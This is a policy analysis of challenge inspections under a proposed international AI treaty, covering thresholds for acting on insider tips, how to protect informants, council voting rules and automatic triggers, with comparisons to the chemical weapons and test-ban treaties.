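Whether 38% is enough depends on the inspection. If the inspection costs 1 unit, a false alarm adds 9 and detection averts a loss of 100, the thresholds are:

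| Chance of detecting a violation | Threshold | Tip alone (38%) | Corroborated tip (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | Inspect | Inspect |
| 10% | 53% | Do not inspect | Inspect |

Counting chips in a warehouse might resemble the first row, and searching a few laptops for forbidden research might resemble the second. The same informant could therefore be convincing enough to justify one inspection but not the other.

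An insider who gives a building and room number makes the claim easier to check, which can raise *p*. Inspectors also know where to look, which raises *d* and so lowers the threshold. A treaty's rules on tips should therefore call for details that inspectors can use, not only confidence that a violation has occurred.

States can also lower the threshold by making inspections less of an accusation. If the only burden of a false alarm were the inspection itself, the threshold would fall from 17% to 2%, the share of violators among all the sites. This supports the experts at Tucker's workshop who wanted challenge inspections to become ordinary, and it helps explain the IAEA's lower threshold for complementary access.

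The weakest number in the example is the 2%. Nobody knows how many states or companies would cheat on an AI treaty, and the historical record of tips gives no hit rate to put in its place. The result changes a great deal with the starting assumption:

| Share of sites in violation | Probability after a tip | Probability after corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6% | 23% |
| 2% | 38% | 75% |
| 10% | 77% | 94% |

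A council member who trusts the suspected state might start from the first row and a suspicious one from the last, so they could agree completely about the informant and still disagree about whether to send inspectors. Corroboration narrows this gap only slowly. In the first row, even a corroborated tip falls short of the 53% needed when detection is unlikely.

Tips about small projects are also less trustworthy, because fewer real insiders report them and a larger share of tips therefore come from people who are mistaken or lying. If a secret team has only a few loyal members, an insider may report it 3% of the time instead of 30%. If false tips about such teams remain as common as before, a tip is then right only 6% of the time. Small innocent teams would probably attract fewer false tips too, so 6% may be too pessimistic.

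### When the possible loss is enormous

The rule leads to a strange result if the possible loss is very large. If *L* is 10,000 instead of 100 and the chance of detection is 50%, the threshold falls to 0.2%. That is below the 2% of sites in violation, so under the rule inspectors would visit every site without waiting for a tip.

Scher and colleagues would probably accept such a high value for *L*, since they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. A government that considers superintelligence a distant or exaggerated danger would choose a much lower one. The formula doesn't determine which value is right, but it shows that people who argue about whether a tip is "credible" may really be disagreeing about how dangerous the suspected activity is. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Florida v. J.L.*, where it left open whether a tip about a bomb would need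 as much support as a tip about a gun.

Inspecting a site without suspicion can be reasonable, as routine inspections show. But no inspectorate could visit 10,000 sites at short notice, and the draft AI agreement caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. Under such a limit, a tip has to be judged by whether it deserves an inspection more than other tips do, rather than by whether it passes a threshold.

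In the same example, 20 random inspections would reach 0.4 violators on average, and inspectors would detect half of those. Twenty inspections based on tips would reach between seven and eight, and 20 based on corroborated tips would reach 15. So even when the stakes are high enough to justify inspecting everyone, tips remain valuable because they direct scarce inspections to likely violators.

A tip that is less likely to be true can be the better one to follow if an inspection is more likely to detect the violation. If *L* is very large and equal for all sites, the ranking depends almost entirely on *p* multiplied by *d*. A corroborated report of forbidden research might have a 75% chance of being true and a 10% chance of leading to detection, for a score of 0.075. An uncorroborated report of a hidden data center might have a 38% chance of being true and a 50% chance of leading to detection,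 for a score of 0.19. The council should inspect the data center first, unless it believes the research is more than about 2.5 times as dangerous.

### Inspections that clear a violator

An inspection that misses a real violation can do harm, which the rule so far does not account for. A clean result can shield a guilty state, as happened when scientists at Syria's Barzah centre cited inspections of the centre as support. Other governments also cannot tell a missed violation from a false alarm, so the requesting state suffers the same embarrassment in either case.

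Suppose, then, that a miss costs 9 units, as much as a false alarm. With *M* for that cost, the threshold becomes

(*k* + *F*) ÷ (*dL* + *F* − (1 − *d*)*M*)

If the chance of detection is 50%, the threshold rises only from 17% to 18%. If the chance is 10%, it rises from 53% to 92%, so even the corroborated tip no longer justifies an inspection. If a miss does 10 units of harm, the threshold reaches 100%, and the council should not send inspectors even if certain of the violation. It would do better to wait for a chance to catch the violator with more chips, or to look for an informant who knows where the files are.

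Governments could reduce this harm by giving a clean result only as much weight as the inspection's chance of detection justifies. If a site has a 38% chance of being in violation and an inspection with a 50% chance of detecting a violation finds nothing, the probability falls to 23%. After an inspection with a 10% chance of detection, it falls only to 36%. The inspectors' report could state how likely they were to have found a violation, so that a state could not present a two-hour visit in which they saw only blank screens as proof of innocence.

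In the first case, 23% is still above the original threshold of 17%, so a second inspection is justified under the rule. A second clean result would bring the probability down to 13%, and inspections should then stop. This assumes the second team has a fresh 50% chance of success. If the first team failed because the operator had moved the equipment elsewhere, a second visit to the same building would be a waste.

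### Planted tips

The share of innocent sites with a tip would rise above 1% if someone had a reason to send false ones. A government that is cheating could send false tips about clean sites to use up inspectors' time and make informants look unreliable. A rival might want inspectors inside a competitor's data center. Employees may also lie for money. Baker and colleagues warn that rewards could encourage fake allegations, and suggest paying only when someone can confirm the allegation independently. That would discourage employees from lying for money, but it would not deter a government, which does not need the reward.

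Fewer than 200 planted tips would remove the case for acting on any single tip. In the example, insiders mistakenly or maliciously reported 98 innocent sites, and a tip is right 38% of the time. If planted tips raise the number of innocent sites reported to 294, a tip is right only 17% of the time, which is exactly the threshold for the easier kind of inspection. Anonymous messages take almost no effort or money to send, and a state could have AI systems write convincing ones in any quantity.

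Corroboration protects against a false tip only if whoever is behind the tip could not have arranged the supporting evidence. A foreign rival can forge a memo but can't easily make a warehouse draw a megawatt of power, whereas the suspected state can. It could run heaters in an empty hall, send trucks there at night and then let someone "leak" the address. Satellite pictures and electricity bills would support the tip, but inspectors would find only heaters. If a tip may come from the suspected government itself, better corroboration would be evidence that government would not want to reveal, such as chips missing from a register.

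The informant's identity matters for the same reason. In *Florida v. J.L.* the court contrasted the anonymous caller with a known informant, whose reputation police can assess and whom they can hold responsible for lying. Confirming an informant's job and questioning him more than once would expose most hoaxes, but might not expose a real employee sent by an intelligence service with a prepared story.

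Penalties would deter some false requests but few false tips. Under the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty published by CTBTO, a council that rejects a request as frivolous or abusive may make the requesting state pay for the preparations. It may also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. These penalties are clearer than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they would discourage a government from inventing an informant. But they fall on the requesting state, which may itself have been deceived. If the penalties were too harsh, honest governments would ignore true tips for fear of being penalized if the tips proved wrong.

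### Smaller steps for weaker tips

An inspectorate has options between a full inspection and doing nothing. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to inconclusive findings, including "merely suggestive evidence" from whistleblowers. The first would be a request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from the states concerned.

The next step is a focused investigation, in which inspectors would use their normal methods more intensively on the suspected organisation, for example by interviewing more of its staff or rerunning a larger sample of its declared jobs. The IAEA does something similar when it repeats the inventory of a nuclear facility's material. Repeating an inventory is slow, and the expense also gives operators a reason to keep their records in order.

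If doubts remain, inspectors could use more intrusive checks than the treaty normally allows. A test that usually reports only whether a model complies could reveal more detail. The operator's own employees could examine the declarations first, and foreign inspectors could read the code if that did not settle the matter. In an extreme case, the inspectorate could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips as a precaution during the investigation.

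The threshold formula gives a rough idea of which tips are good enough for each step. The table keeps *L* at 100 and compares three grades of tip. An anonymous tip, which turns up at 5% of innocent sites instead of 1%, is right 11% of the time. A tip from an identified insider is right 38% of the time, and a corroborated one 75%. The costs and chances are again illustrative. For a pause, *d* is the chance that it stops the violation.

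| Response | *k* | *F* | *d* | Threshold | Weakest tip that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% | 5% | Anonymous |
| Focused investigation | 1 | 1 | 20% | 10% | Anonymous, but only just |
| More intrusive checks, or a challenge inspection | 1 | 9 | 50% | 17% | Identified insider |
| Precautionary pause | 5 | 95 | 90% | 54% | Corroborated |

The more harm an action would do if the tip were false, the stronger the evidence for it should be, and this order matters more than the exact percentages. Asking a question does little harm, so an anonymous message can justify it, provided the question doesn't reveal the informant. Reading a company's code permanently exposes its secrets, so the inspectorate should at least know who is making the accusation and how they know. Switching off a large data center could cost an innocent owner a fortune and interrupt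 services that many people use, so it should require independent evidence as well as a tip.

Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to deter a state from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. A single tip seems a poor basis for these penalties, because they harm the accused state without helping anyone find out whether the tip is true.

These steps work best at declared data centers, where inspectors already have logs to check and staff to interview. They help much less at an undeclared warehouse, where there is no normal monitoring to intensify. A pause at declared sites also would not stop chips at unknown locations. For a hidden cluster, the practical options are to ask the government about it or send inspectors.

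Asking the state for an explanation first can also undermine the inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, which is ample time to delete a model. If asking reduces the chance of detection from 50% to 10%, the threshold for a later inspection rises from 17% to 53%. A 38% tip would then justify an inspection before the question but not after it.

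The test-ban treaty avoids some of this delay by letting clarification and the decision on an inspection proceed at the same time. The Director-General asks the suspected state for an explanation as soon as an inspection request arrives, and the state must answer within 72 hours. The council must decide within 96 hours of the inspection request. FAS describes this as a compromise between states that wanted compulsory clarification first and states that feared losing short-lived evidence. The arrangement also gives the suspected state a reason to answer quickly, because the council can approve the inspection without waiting for a late reply.

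Three days is still far too long to wait when the evidence is computer files, which can be deleted much sooner. If a tip concerns thousands of installed chips, a council has time to ask the accused state for an explanation before sending inspectors, especially if foreign officials are already watching the gates. If the tip concerns a model or a research project, inspectors should ask for the explanation when they arrive.

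## Can inspectors act on a tip without exposing the person who gave it?

Inspectors can often hide the source of a tip about a large declared site, where many people know what goes on and visits are common. They can seldom do so for a small secret project, because when they turn up at a hidden room, its owner knows that one of the few people who knew about it has probably talked. The danger is greatest for insiders who stay in their jobs, unlike defectors such as Pasechnik, who had already left when they spoke.

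### How an inspection points to its source

A state that requests a challenge inspection need not name its source, but the accused government still learns a good deal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the requesting state should mark the site on a diagram with coordinates, to the nearest second if possible. A second of latitude is about 31 metres, so the coordinates can identify a single building. The Director-General then sends the accused state the whole request, including the stated grounds. After their briefing at the site, the inspectors must also give their hosts a plan of the areas they want to enter.

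Even careful wording can give a source away. In the fictional D.I.R.E. case, the inspectors' orders mention "a report by a U.S. citizen" and leave out the worker who talked. But inspectors have to tell the host their orders when they land. The police in D.I.R.E. could then list the Americans who had recently been near the complex and find out whom they had met.

To see how quickly the list of suspects shrinks, suppose an engineer reports a forbidden training run at a company whose team is as large as the one behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to that model, 85 of them core contributors. The last two headcounts in the table are invented.

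| What the request reveals | People who could have known | Average chance that each is the source |
|---|---|---|
| The company secretly trained a forbidden model | 287 | 0.3% |
| The model used a method known only to core staff | 85 | 1.2% |
| The run took place in Hall 4 in the second week of March | 12 | 8% |
| Someone altered the logs on the last night | 3 | 33% |

Inspectors most need the last two details, which show where to look and what to check, but these details also do the most to expose the engineer. The company can narrow the list further with what it already knows, such as who had argued with a manager or travelled abroad. If it can't decide between three people, it can punish all of them.

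Details that seem harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. If each of three unrelated facts is known to a fifth of the 287 staff, only about two people know all three. An inspectorate that wants to protect a source therefore has to consider all the details in its request together, and ideally ask the source who else knows each fact.

### A model of whistleblowing under threat

Bans on retaliation and offers of asylum help mainly after the accused has identified the source, so inspectors also need ways to keep the source from being identified. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model the problem as a game with three players. An authority can intervene against a possible wrongdoer, and a monitor sees what the wrongdoer does. The wrongdoer can't see the monitor's reports but can threaten to punish the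 monitor if the authority intervenes.

A simplified version shows why such a threat can work so well. Let *a* be the chance of an inspection if an insider reports a violation, and *b* the chance if she stays silent. If the accused will inflict a punishment of size *H* on her whenever inspectors come, reporting costs her an extra (*a* − *b*)*H* on average. If reporting is worth *V* to her, as a matter of conscience or for a reward, the smallest threat that keeps her silent is

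*H* = *V* ÷ (*a* − *b*)

If inspectors follow up every report and never come otherwise, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. A threat of size *V* then silences her, and the accused loses nothing by making it, because no inspectors come and nobody has to carry out the threat.

Inspections without a tip make the threat expensive. Inspectors now sometimes come although she has kept quiet, and the accused has to punish her anyway, or the threat is empty. If each unit of punishment costs the accused one unit, for example in lost staff or bad publicity, the average cost of keeping her silent is *bH*:

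| Inspection after a tip (*a*) | Inspection without a tip (*b*) | Smallest threat that silences her | Average cost to the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0*V* | 0 |
| 80% | 0% | 1.25*V* | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.7*V* | 0.33*V* |
| 60% | 30% | 3.3*V* | 1.0*V* |

The second row shows that ignoring some tips achieves little by itself, because the accused still loses nothing by making the threat. Once some inspections happen without a tip, the accused's loss depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which the inspectorate can lower by making more of these inspections or acting on fewer tips. The threat fails if the accused would lose more by making it than it gains from the informant's silence, or if it can't inflict a large enough punishment. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority that responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them.

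This protection puts people who have said nothing at risk. To be sure of punishing the source, the accused would have to punish them too, and some governments might do that.

A field test suggests that people speak more freely when they can deny having spoken. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by telephone for *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*. One version of the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a manager who saw a complaint could not be sure that the worker had made it. In that version, reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% of workers to about 6%, reports of sexual harassment from 1.8% to about 7%, and reports of threatening behaviour from 9.9% to about 14%.

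The method suits a survey better than an inspectorate. If 6% of workers have a real complaint and the survey turns 20% of the other answers into complaints, about 25% of all answers are recorded as complaints. Researchers can calculate the true 6% from that total, but only about a quarter of the individual complaints are genuine. An inspectorate has to choose a particular building, so protecting workers this way would leave it with much weaker evidence.

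### Whether the model fits states

Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that retaliating against an informant also harms the wrongdoer. That is plausible for a company that depends on its reputation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A dictatorship would face less embarrassment for jailing an engineer, though it might need the engineer's skills.

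In the model, the accused sees only whether an inspection happens. In practice, a government may also intercept the tip or learn of it from a council member. The inspectors also name a place and give reasons, which gives the government more information than the inspection alone.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the authority can commit in advance to fixed chances of inspection. A council that votes on each case will struggle to ignore a convincing tip about a dangerous project, or to send inspectors somewhere for no reason. It could instead let the inspectorate's staff draw random sites by a rule members had agreed beforehand. Even then, a frightened government might punish people before any inspectors arrived. The model is therefore a good guide to what makes threats easy to use, but not to how many random visits are enough.

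### Hiding a tip-led visit among random ones

The obvious way to use the model is to mix random visits with visits based on tips. The random visits would need their own provision in the draft AI treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because Article X requires "credible information" for challenge inspections.

Suppose a treaty allows 20 visits a year in one country, five based on tips and 15 random. An outsider would estimate a 25% chance that any given visit began with a tip. But a violator knows more than an outsider, and its estimate depends on how likely its own site was to be picked at random.

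In the next table, the violator thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has reported it this year, and a report raises the chance of a visit to 50%.

| Sites from which inspectors draw the 15 random visits | Chance of a visit without a tip | Chance that someone reported, once inspectors arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 declared data centers | 30% | 8% |
| The 100 warehouses that use the most power | 15% | 15% |
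| 10,000 ordinary buildings | 0.15% | 95% |

Three-quarters of the visits are random in every row, but in the last row the random visits give an informant almost no protection. Random visits protect informants well at declared data centers, but they do little for someone who reports a hidden cluster unless inspectors can make a short list of similar sites that includes it. Inspectors could use high power use to make such a list for a cluster of 1,000 chips, but not for one of 16.

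Random visits made as cover for tip-led ones also use up inspections. With the illustrative figures from the evidence threshold, where a tip is right 38% of the time and inspectors detect half of the violations at the sites they visit, 20 tip-led visits would catch about four violators. Five tip-led and 15 random visits would catch about one. If the inspectorate has only five good tips, however, the random visits don't replace any tip-led ones, and the only downsides are the expense and the loss of goodwill. Those might even be outweighed if insiders who would otherwise stay silent start to report.

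Inspectors can also hide a tip among other choices within a single site, which takes less effort. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may ask them to choose a certain number of rooms rather than see them all. If they may enter five of 15 rooms, they can include the one they were tipped about. With three people working in each room, the host would then have 15 possible sources to suspect instead of three. But inspectors must also avoid activities irrelevant to the concern, so the other four rooms need a plausible connection to it.

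A tip is even easier to hide in checks of computer records. Inspectors who already rerun 75 randomly chosen jobs from a data center's log could add the one an insider named, and the operator would see 76 similar requests. The extra job takes almost no time and makes detection far more likely. This works only if inspectors may choose the jobs themselves. A company worried about its secrets might insist on a joint lottery, which would prevent inspectors from adding the job.

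### Finding other grounds, or waiting

Inspectors can also use a tip only to decide where to look for other evidence, and then base the request on that evidence. The IAEA based its 1993 demand in North Korea on its own samples and on satellite pictures, so the government had no particular reason to look for an informant. After a tip about a warehouse, analysts might find electricity records or a shortfall in a chip register that would justify a visit.

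The other evidence has to be strong enough to explain the visit. If it is a picture of one ordinary warehouse among thousands, the owner will wonder why anyone looked there. Looking for such evidence also takes time and may alert the owner, for instance when someone asks the electricity company for records. If the target is a few researchers with a small, legal set of chips, there may be no outside evidence to find. Council members who vote on the publicly stated grounds may also later resent not being told about the tip.

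Delaying the inspection also helps protect the source, because it weakens the link between an event and the visit. If inspectors arrive three days after someone altered a log, the company will suspect whoever was on duty. If they arrive three months later, colleagues, auditors and repair staff may have heard about it, and the source may have found another job or left the country.

How much harm a delay does depends on the violation. An installed cluster may still be there after a month, but 1,000 H100s can reach the draft agreement's limit in 12 days. A cluster of 100 would need about four months, so inspectors could wait a few weeks and still stop the run. Waiting is a poor choice when the evidence is files, which someone may delete at any time. At a declared site, the best compromise may be to make the check at the next routine visit, if one is due soon.

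### Regular visits by staff

An insider also has to pass on the tip without anyone noticing. Baker and colleagues point out that secure internet tools were not designed for people whose employer films them or has tampered with their computers. They propose that employees visit a building that the inspectorate physically controls, perhaps a small office near their own. The company would have to send relevant staff there regularly, so a visit would not single anyone out. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, since an informant might otherwise be noticed for staying longer than the others.

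During the visit, an employee could check the company's declarations about her own work. The company would put the declarations on a computer in the building, and representatives of the company and the inspectorate would supervise its use without seeing the screen. This would keep the company's secrets from the inspector and make the employee harder to intimidate, although the company's representative could still watch her reactions. The inspectorate could take a hash of the files to check that the company had made the same claims elsewhere.

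The two sides would also agree on which questions inspectors may ask. The company could then learn from its staff if an inspector had pressed them for trade secrets. This would make companies more willing to accept the visits, but a manager who is allowed to ask staff about their interviews can also use that conversation to intimidate them.

If each person on a team of 287 went for a 20-minute interview every three months, the interviews would take about 380 hours a year, well within one interviewer's working time. Baker and colleagues warn that covering everyone is impractical at the largest firms. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. Interviewing everyone at one of them on the same schedule would take about 133,000 hours a year, or more than 80 full-time interviewers, whereas the whole OPCW has about 100 enforcement staff.

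The inspectorate would therefore have to concentrate on the most relevant staff, but the company might lie about who they are. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest checking publications and social media, testing whether people know what their job requires, and comparing the group's size with what is normal. A company that sent impostors would also have to trust them not to reveal the deception. Less closely watched employees, such as some suppliers' staff, could still use anonymous internet channels.

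With quarterly visits, an insider who discovers a violation at a random moment would also wait about six weeks on average for her next interview, long enough for 1,000 chips to finish three forbidden runs. Monthly visits would cut the average wait to about two weeks but triple the number of interviews.

The more serious limit, which Baker and colleagues admit, is that a violator may be able to find enough loyal people and tell each of them very little. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 82% in a team of 85 but only 11% in a team of six. Members of the small team also have more to fear, since each is one of six suspects. Careful selection would lower the 2% chance further.

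Automation could shrink teams further. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

Regular visits hide who reported, but the inspectorate's next step can still expose her. If inspectors go straight from the interviews to Hall 4, the company can narrow its suspects to the people who knew about it. The inspectorate therefore needs to combine the visits with random checks or other evidence. An interviewer could also ask the employee how many colleagues know what she knows, and let her decide whether the inspectorate may act on it yet.

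### Where AI staff can report in late 2026

AI workers in the United States and Europe have several official places to report, but none is an international inspectorate. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers reports to the state's Attorney General, to a federal authority, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel (California Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Models*). An anonymous channel is little help to someone in a small team, because her employer may recognise her from the contents of the report.

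SB 53 has other gaps. Sayidali and colleagues criticise its threshold for safety warnings, a "catastrophic" risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the protections cover only employees with contracts under California law. Legislators removed contractors from these provisions, according to the California State Assembly, although contractors may be the ones who build or guard a hidden data center. The Attorney General must start publishing annual summaries of the reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. If there are few reports, even a summary could help a company guess who made one.

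In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an online portal, without giving their names if they prefer, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The state's RAISE Act will add another channel when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Developers and members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. They will have to give the date and a short description, details that can narrow down who made the report.

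Congress has been slower. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken a law, and in June 2026 two senators offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

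People who work with AI developers can anonymously report suspected breaches of the European Union's AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office, through an online tool that opened in November 2025. This is the closest of these channels to an international one because the AI Office serves many countries, but the office enforces EU law and has no power to inspect sites under an arms-control treaty.

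Under an AI treaty, these authorities could still pass a tip to a government willing to request an inspection. That might work well if a company were hiding a project from its own government, but it would fail if the government were running the project, because the employee would be reporting the project to the government responsible for it.

*Article X* would let insiders contact the inspectorate directly, and would also require each member state to run a domestic channel connected to it. Someone accusing her own government would do better to contact the inspectorate directly. Officials could reveal an informant's identity only when "strictly necessary", and an unauthorised leak would violate the treaty. Even without a leak, the government might work out who the informant is from the room that inspectors ask to see.

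## Who should be able to start or stop an inspection under an AI treaty?

Any member state, or the inspectorate itself, should be able to start an inspection, and only a large majority of the council should be able to stop one. The United States and China would probably reject this rule, because it would let other governments send inspectors into their most valuable laboratories. They might accept a rule that let each of them block inspections of itself, but that rule would be nearly useless if either government were running a secret project.

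### One dispute under four voting rules

A voting rule matters most when many governments would rather not take sides. Suppose a council has 51 members, as the nuclear test-ban treaty's would, and one state requests an inspection because of an insider's tip. Twenty members support the request, 15 oppose it, and 16 abstain or stay away.

| Rule | Votes needed in a council of 51 | Result |
|---|---|---|
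| Three quarters to stop it (chemical treaty) | 39 against | Goes ahead |
| 30 of 51 to approve it (test-ban treaty) | 30 in favour | Fails |
| Majority to approve it (treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) | 26 in favour | Fails |
| Consensus to approve it (draft by Scher and colleagues) | No objection | Fails |

The 16 members that stay out of the dispute help the requesting state under the chemical treaty's red-light rule and the accused state under the other rules. Many governments trade heavily with both the United States and China and would have good reasons to stay out, so the outcome could depend more on them than on the quality of the tip.

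A red-light rule works best for a government with a frightened informant, because the government doesn't have to convince anyone. It can keep the details from council members who might leak them, and the council cannot delay the inspection with a long debate. But a rival can use the same right to harass a competitor or look for secrets, and an AI laboratory would be a more tempting target than a chemical plant. Neutral inspectors and a limit on requests would reduce this danger. They would not make governments more willing to accuse a powerful state, and no government has used the chemical treaty's right to demand a challenge inspection since 1997.

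Council approval filters out malicious requests. It also makes an inspection harder to dismiss as one rival's harassment, since under the test-ban treaty's rule, a state that turned inspectors away would be defying at least 30 governments. However, the requesting state has to win those votes, and the most persuasive evidence may be the details that expose the insider. The inspection is blocked if 22 council members vote against it or don't vote. The rule is untested because the treaty has never entered into force.

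### Letting the inspectorate start an inspection

An inspectorate that could start inspections itself, as the IAEA can, would spare governments from having to make accusations. Its staff could compare a tip with chip registers, power records and earlier tips. Insiders could also report to the inspectorate instead of a foreign government, since going to a foreign government might count as treason at home.

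*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible arrangement between the United States and China. Each country would declare large training runs in advance, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. The secretariat would request managed access when the evidence suggested a violation. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

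The weakness of this design is that an inspectorate depends on its members for money and access, so its head has reasons to avoid confronting a powerful member. The IAEA appears to have demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state only once, and it chose not to demand one from Syria.

An AI inspectorate might also struggle to hire people who could judge a tip. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years of service, so it loses experienced people.

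The council could let the staff make simple checks, such as counting chips, without its approval, and vote only on visits that would expose a company's code. The IAEA already carries out complementary access without a vote. This arrangement would suit tips about hidden hardware better than tips about research, where inspectors would have to read files.

### Automatic triggers

In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed that inspections start automatically, without anyone having to make an accusation. A global network would collect power-grid data, semiconductor export records, cloud-computing usage patterns and data that operators volunteered, and an unusual reading would trigger an inspection. They argue that states have not requested challenge inspections when the violator had a powerful patron, so an AI treaty can't depend on anyone's willingness to accuse.

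This is the best answer so far to the chemical treaty's main failure. It also gives the inspected state less reason to feel insulted, because the same rule applies to everyone. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't settle how sensitive the triggers should be, which may be the hardest part.

Suppose the network takes one reading a day at each of 10,000 sites in a country, or 3.65 million readings a year. If one innocent reading in 10,000 looked suspicious, the network would order 365 needless inspections a year, but MIRI's two draft treaties allow only 20 a year in each country. Keeping false alarms below 20 would require that fewer than one innocent reading in about 180,000 look suspicious. A trigger that strict would miss small clusters, because their power use hardly stands out.

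The suspected government may also control the data, since it can tell a state-owned electricity company what to report. Foreign export records are harder to falsify, but they don't cover chips a country makes itself. A violator that knew the trigger threshold could keep its power use just below it, or set off alarms at empty buildings to waste the inspectors' time.

How sensitive to make the trigger would also be a political choice. Daley expects opponents of any AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be verified. Governments would therefore argue about the trigger while drafting the treaty, rather than about each inspection later. That would still be an improvement, because they would have to settle the rule before they knew whom it would catch.

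### Could an insider's report be a trigger?

An insider's report should not trigger an inspection automatically, because a hostile government could then direct the inspectors by sending fake reports. If the treaty required reports from two independent insiders, someone would still have to judge whether they really were independent.

However, a report could serve as one of two conditions for an inspection. In the earlier example of 10,000 sites, 200 were in violation, and insiders reported 60 of those along with 98 innocent sites. Suppose a check of power records flags 80% of violators and 5% of innocent sites, and its errors are independent of which sites are reported.

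| Trigger | Inspections | Share that reach a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Power records alone | 650 | 25% |
| Tip alone | 158 | 38% |
| Tip and power records together | 53 | 91% |

The combined trigger reaches only 48 of the 200 violators, compared with 160 for power records alone, but it needs about a twelfth as many inspections. The staff would still have to confirm that the informant works where he says he does, which is much easier than determining whether a government is cheating.

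The combined trigger could also protect the informant, because the inspectorate could cite the power reading as its reason for the visit. This would work only if some readings led to inspections without a tip.

An insider acting alone comes closest to triggering an inspection when inspectors can check the report against the chip register. Suppose a technician in a warehouse sends the serial numbers of 50 chips that the register lists at a declared data center. If the chips are missing from the data center, that justifies an inspection, regardless of who sent the list or why. If the numbers are not on the register, the manufacturer can confirm whether it made the chips.

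None of this helps with forbidden research on a few legal chips. For those tips, a person or a council has to decide.

### MIRI's two drafts

MIRI's researchers have written two versions of a challenge inspection for AI, one in the treaty published with the book and the other in the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues.

| | Treaty published with the book | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
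| Who can put an inspection before the council | A member state, or the inspectorate's analysts | The same |
| Approval | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Access | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Who may search people and vehicles that leave | Officials from a member state or the inspectorate | Officials from a member state |
| Who must approve the inspectors | The inspected state and the requesting state | The same |
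| Yearly limit in each country | 20, which a majority can change | 20, which only consensus can change |

The council in Scher and colleagues' draft begins with two members, the United States and China, and each could block an inspection of itself or an ally. Scher and colleagues name the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model and quote its provision that every member may request an inspection, but their draft reverses the convention's voting rule, so that one vote is enough to stop an inspection instead of the 31 required under the convention.

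Taking away the accused state's vote would not solve this problem, because the accuser would be the only voter left in a council of two. The council would need other voting members. The draft allows the council to expand and to invite other states to its discussions, but the invited states would have no vote.

There is a reasonable argument for the paper's rule. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to dominate any agreement, and think a small council can adapt faster. They also give both countries much access that does not depend on the council. American and Chinese inspectors at a facility must approve in writing any training run large enough to need monitoring, and each country runs its own verification effort. The veto therefore matters mainly at undeclared sites, which unfortunately are also where inspectors most need insiders.

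The rule works better against countries other than the United States and China. If Washington and Beijing agree, they can send inspectors to any other member state, which has no vote. This might stop a secret project in a small country, though governments that could never inspect the two powers in return may be reluctant to join.

Another clause could endanger insiders by requiring the agreement's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, the clause covers a Chinese engineer's report about a secret Chinese laboratory. The draft also requires officials to protect informants' identities, but it does not settle which duty takes priority. The agreement needs an explicit exception to the sharing requirement for reports from insiders.

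Both drafts have gaps that a reluctant state could exploit. The inspectorate keeps lists of approved inspectors, but neither version of *Article X* prevents a state from withdrawing its approval once a request arrives. Withdrawing approval could act as a veto, even under the majority rule. The wording on exit searches also doesn't bar the inspected state's own officials from doing the searches, and they could let trucks leave unsearched.

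The rule appears unchanged since the November 2025 text. A summary MIRI published in May 2026 still describes that text, and a 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues refers readers to the original appendices for the treaty's wording.

### How many inspections a year?

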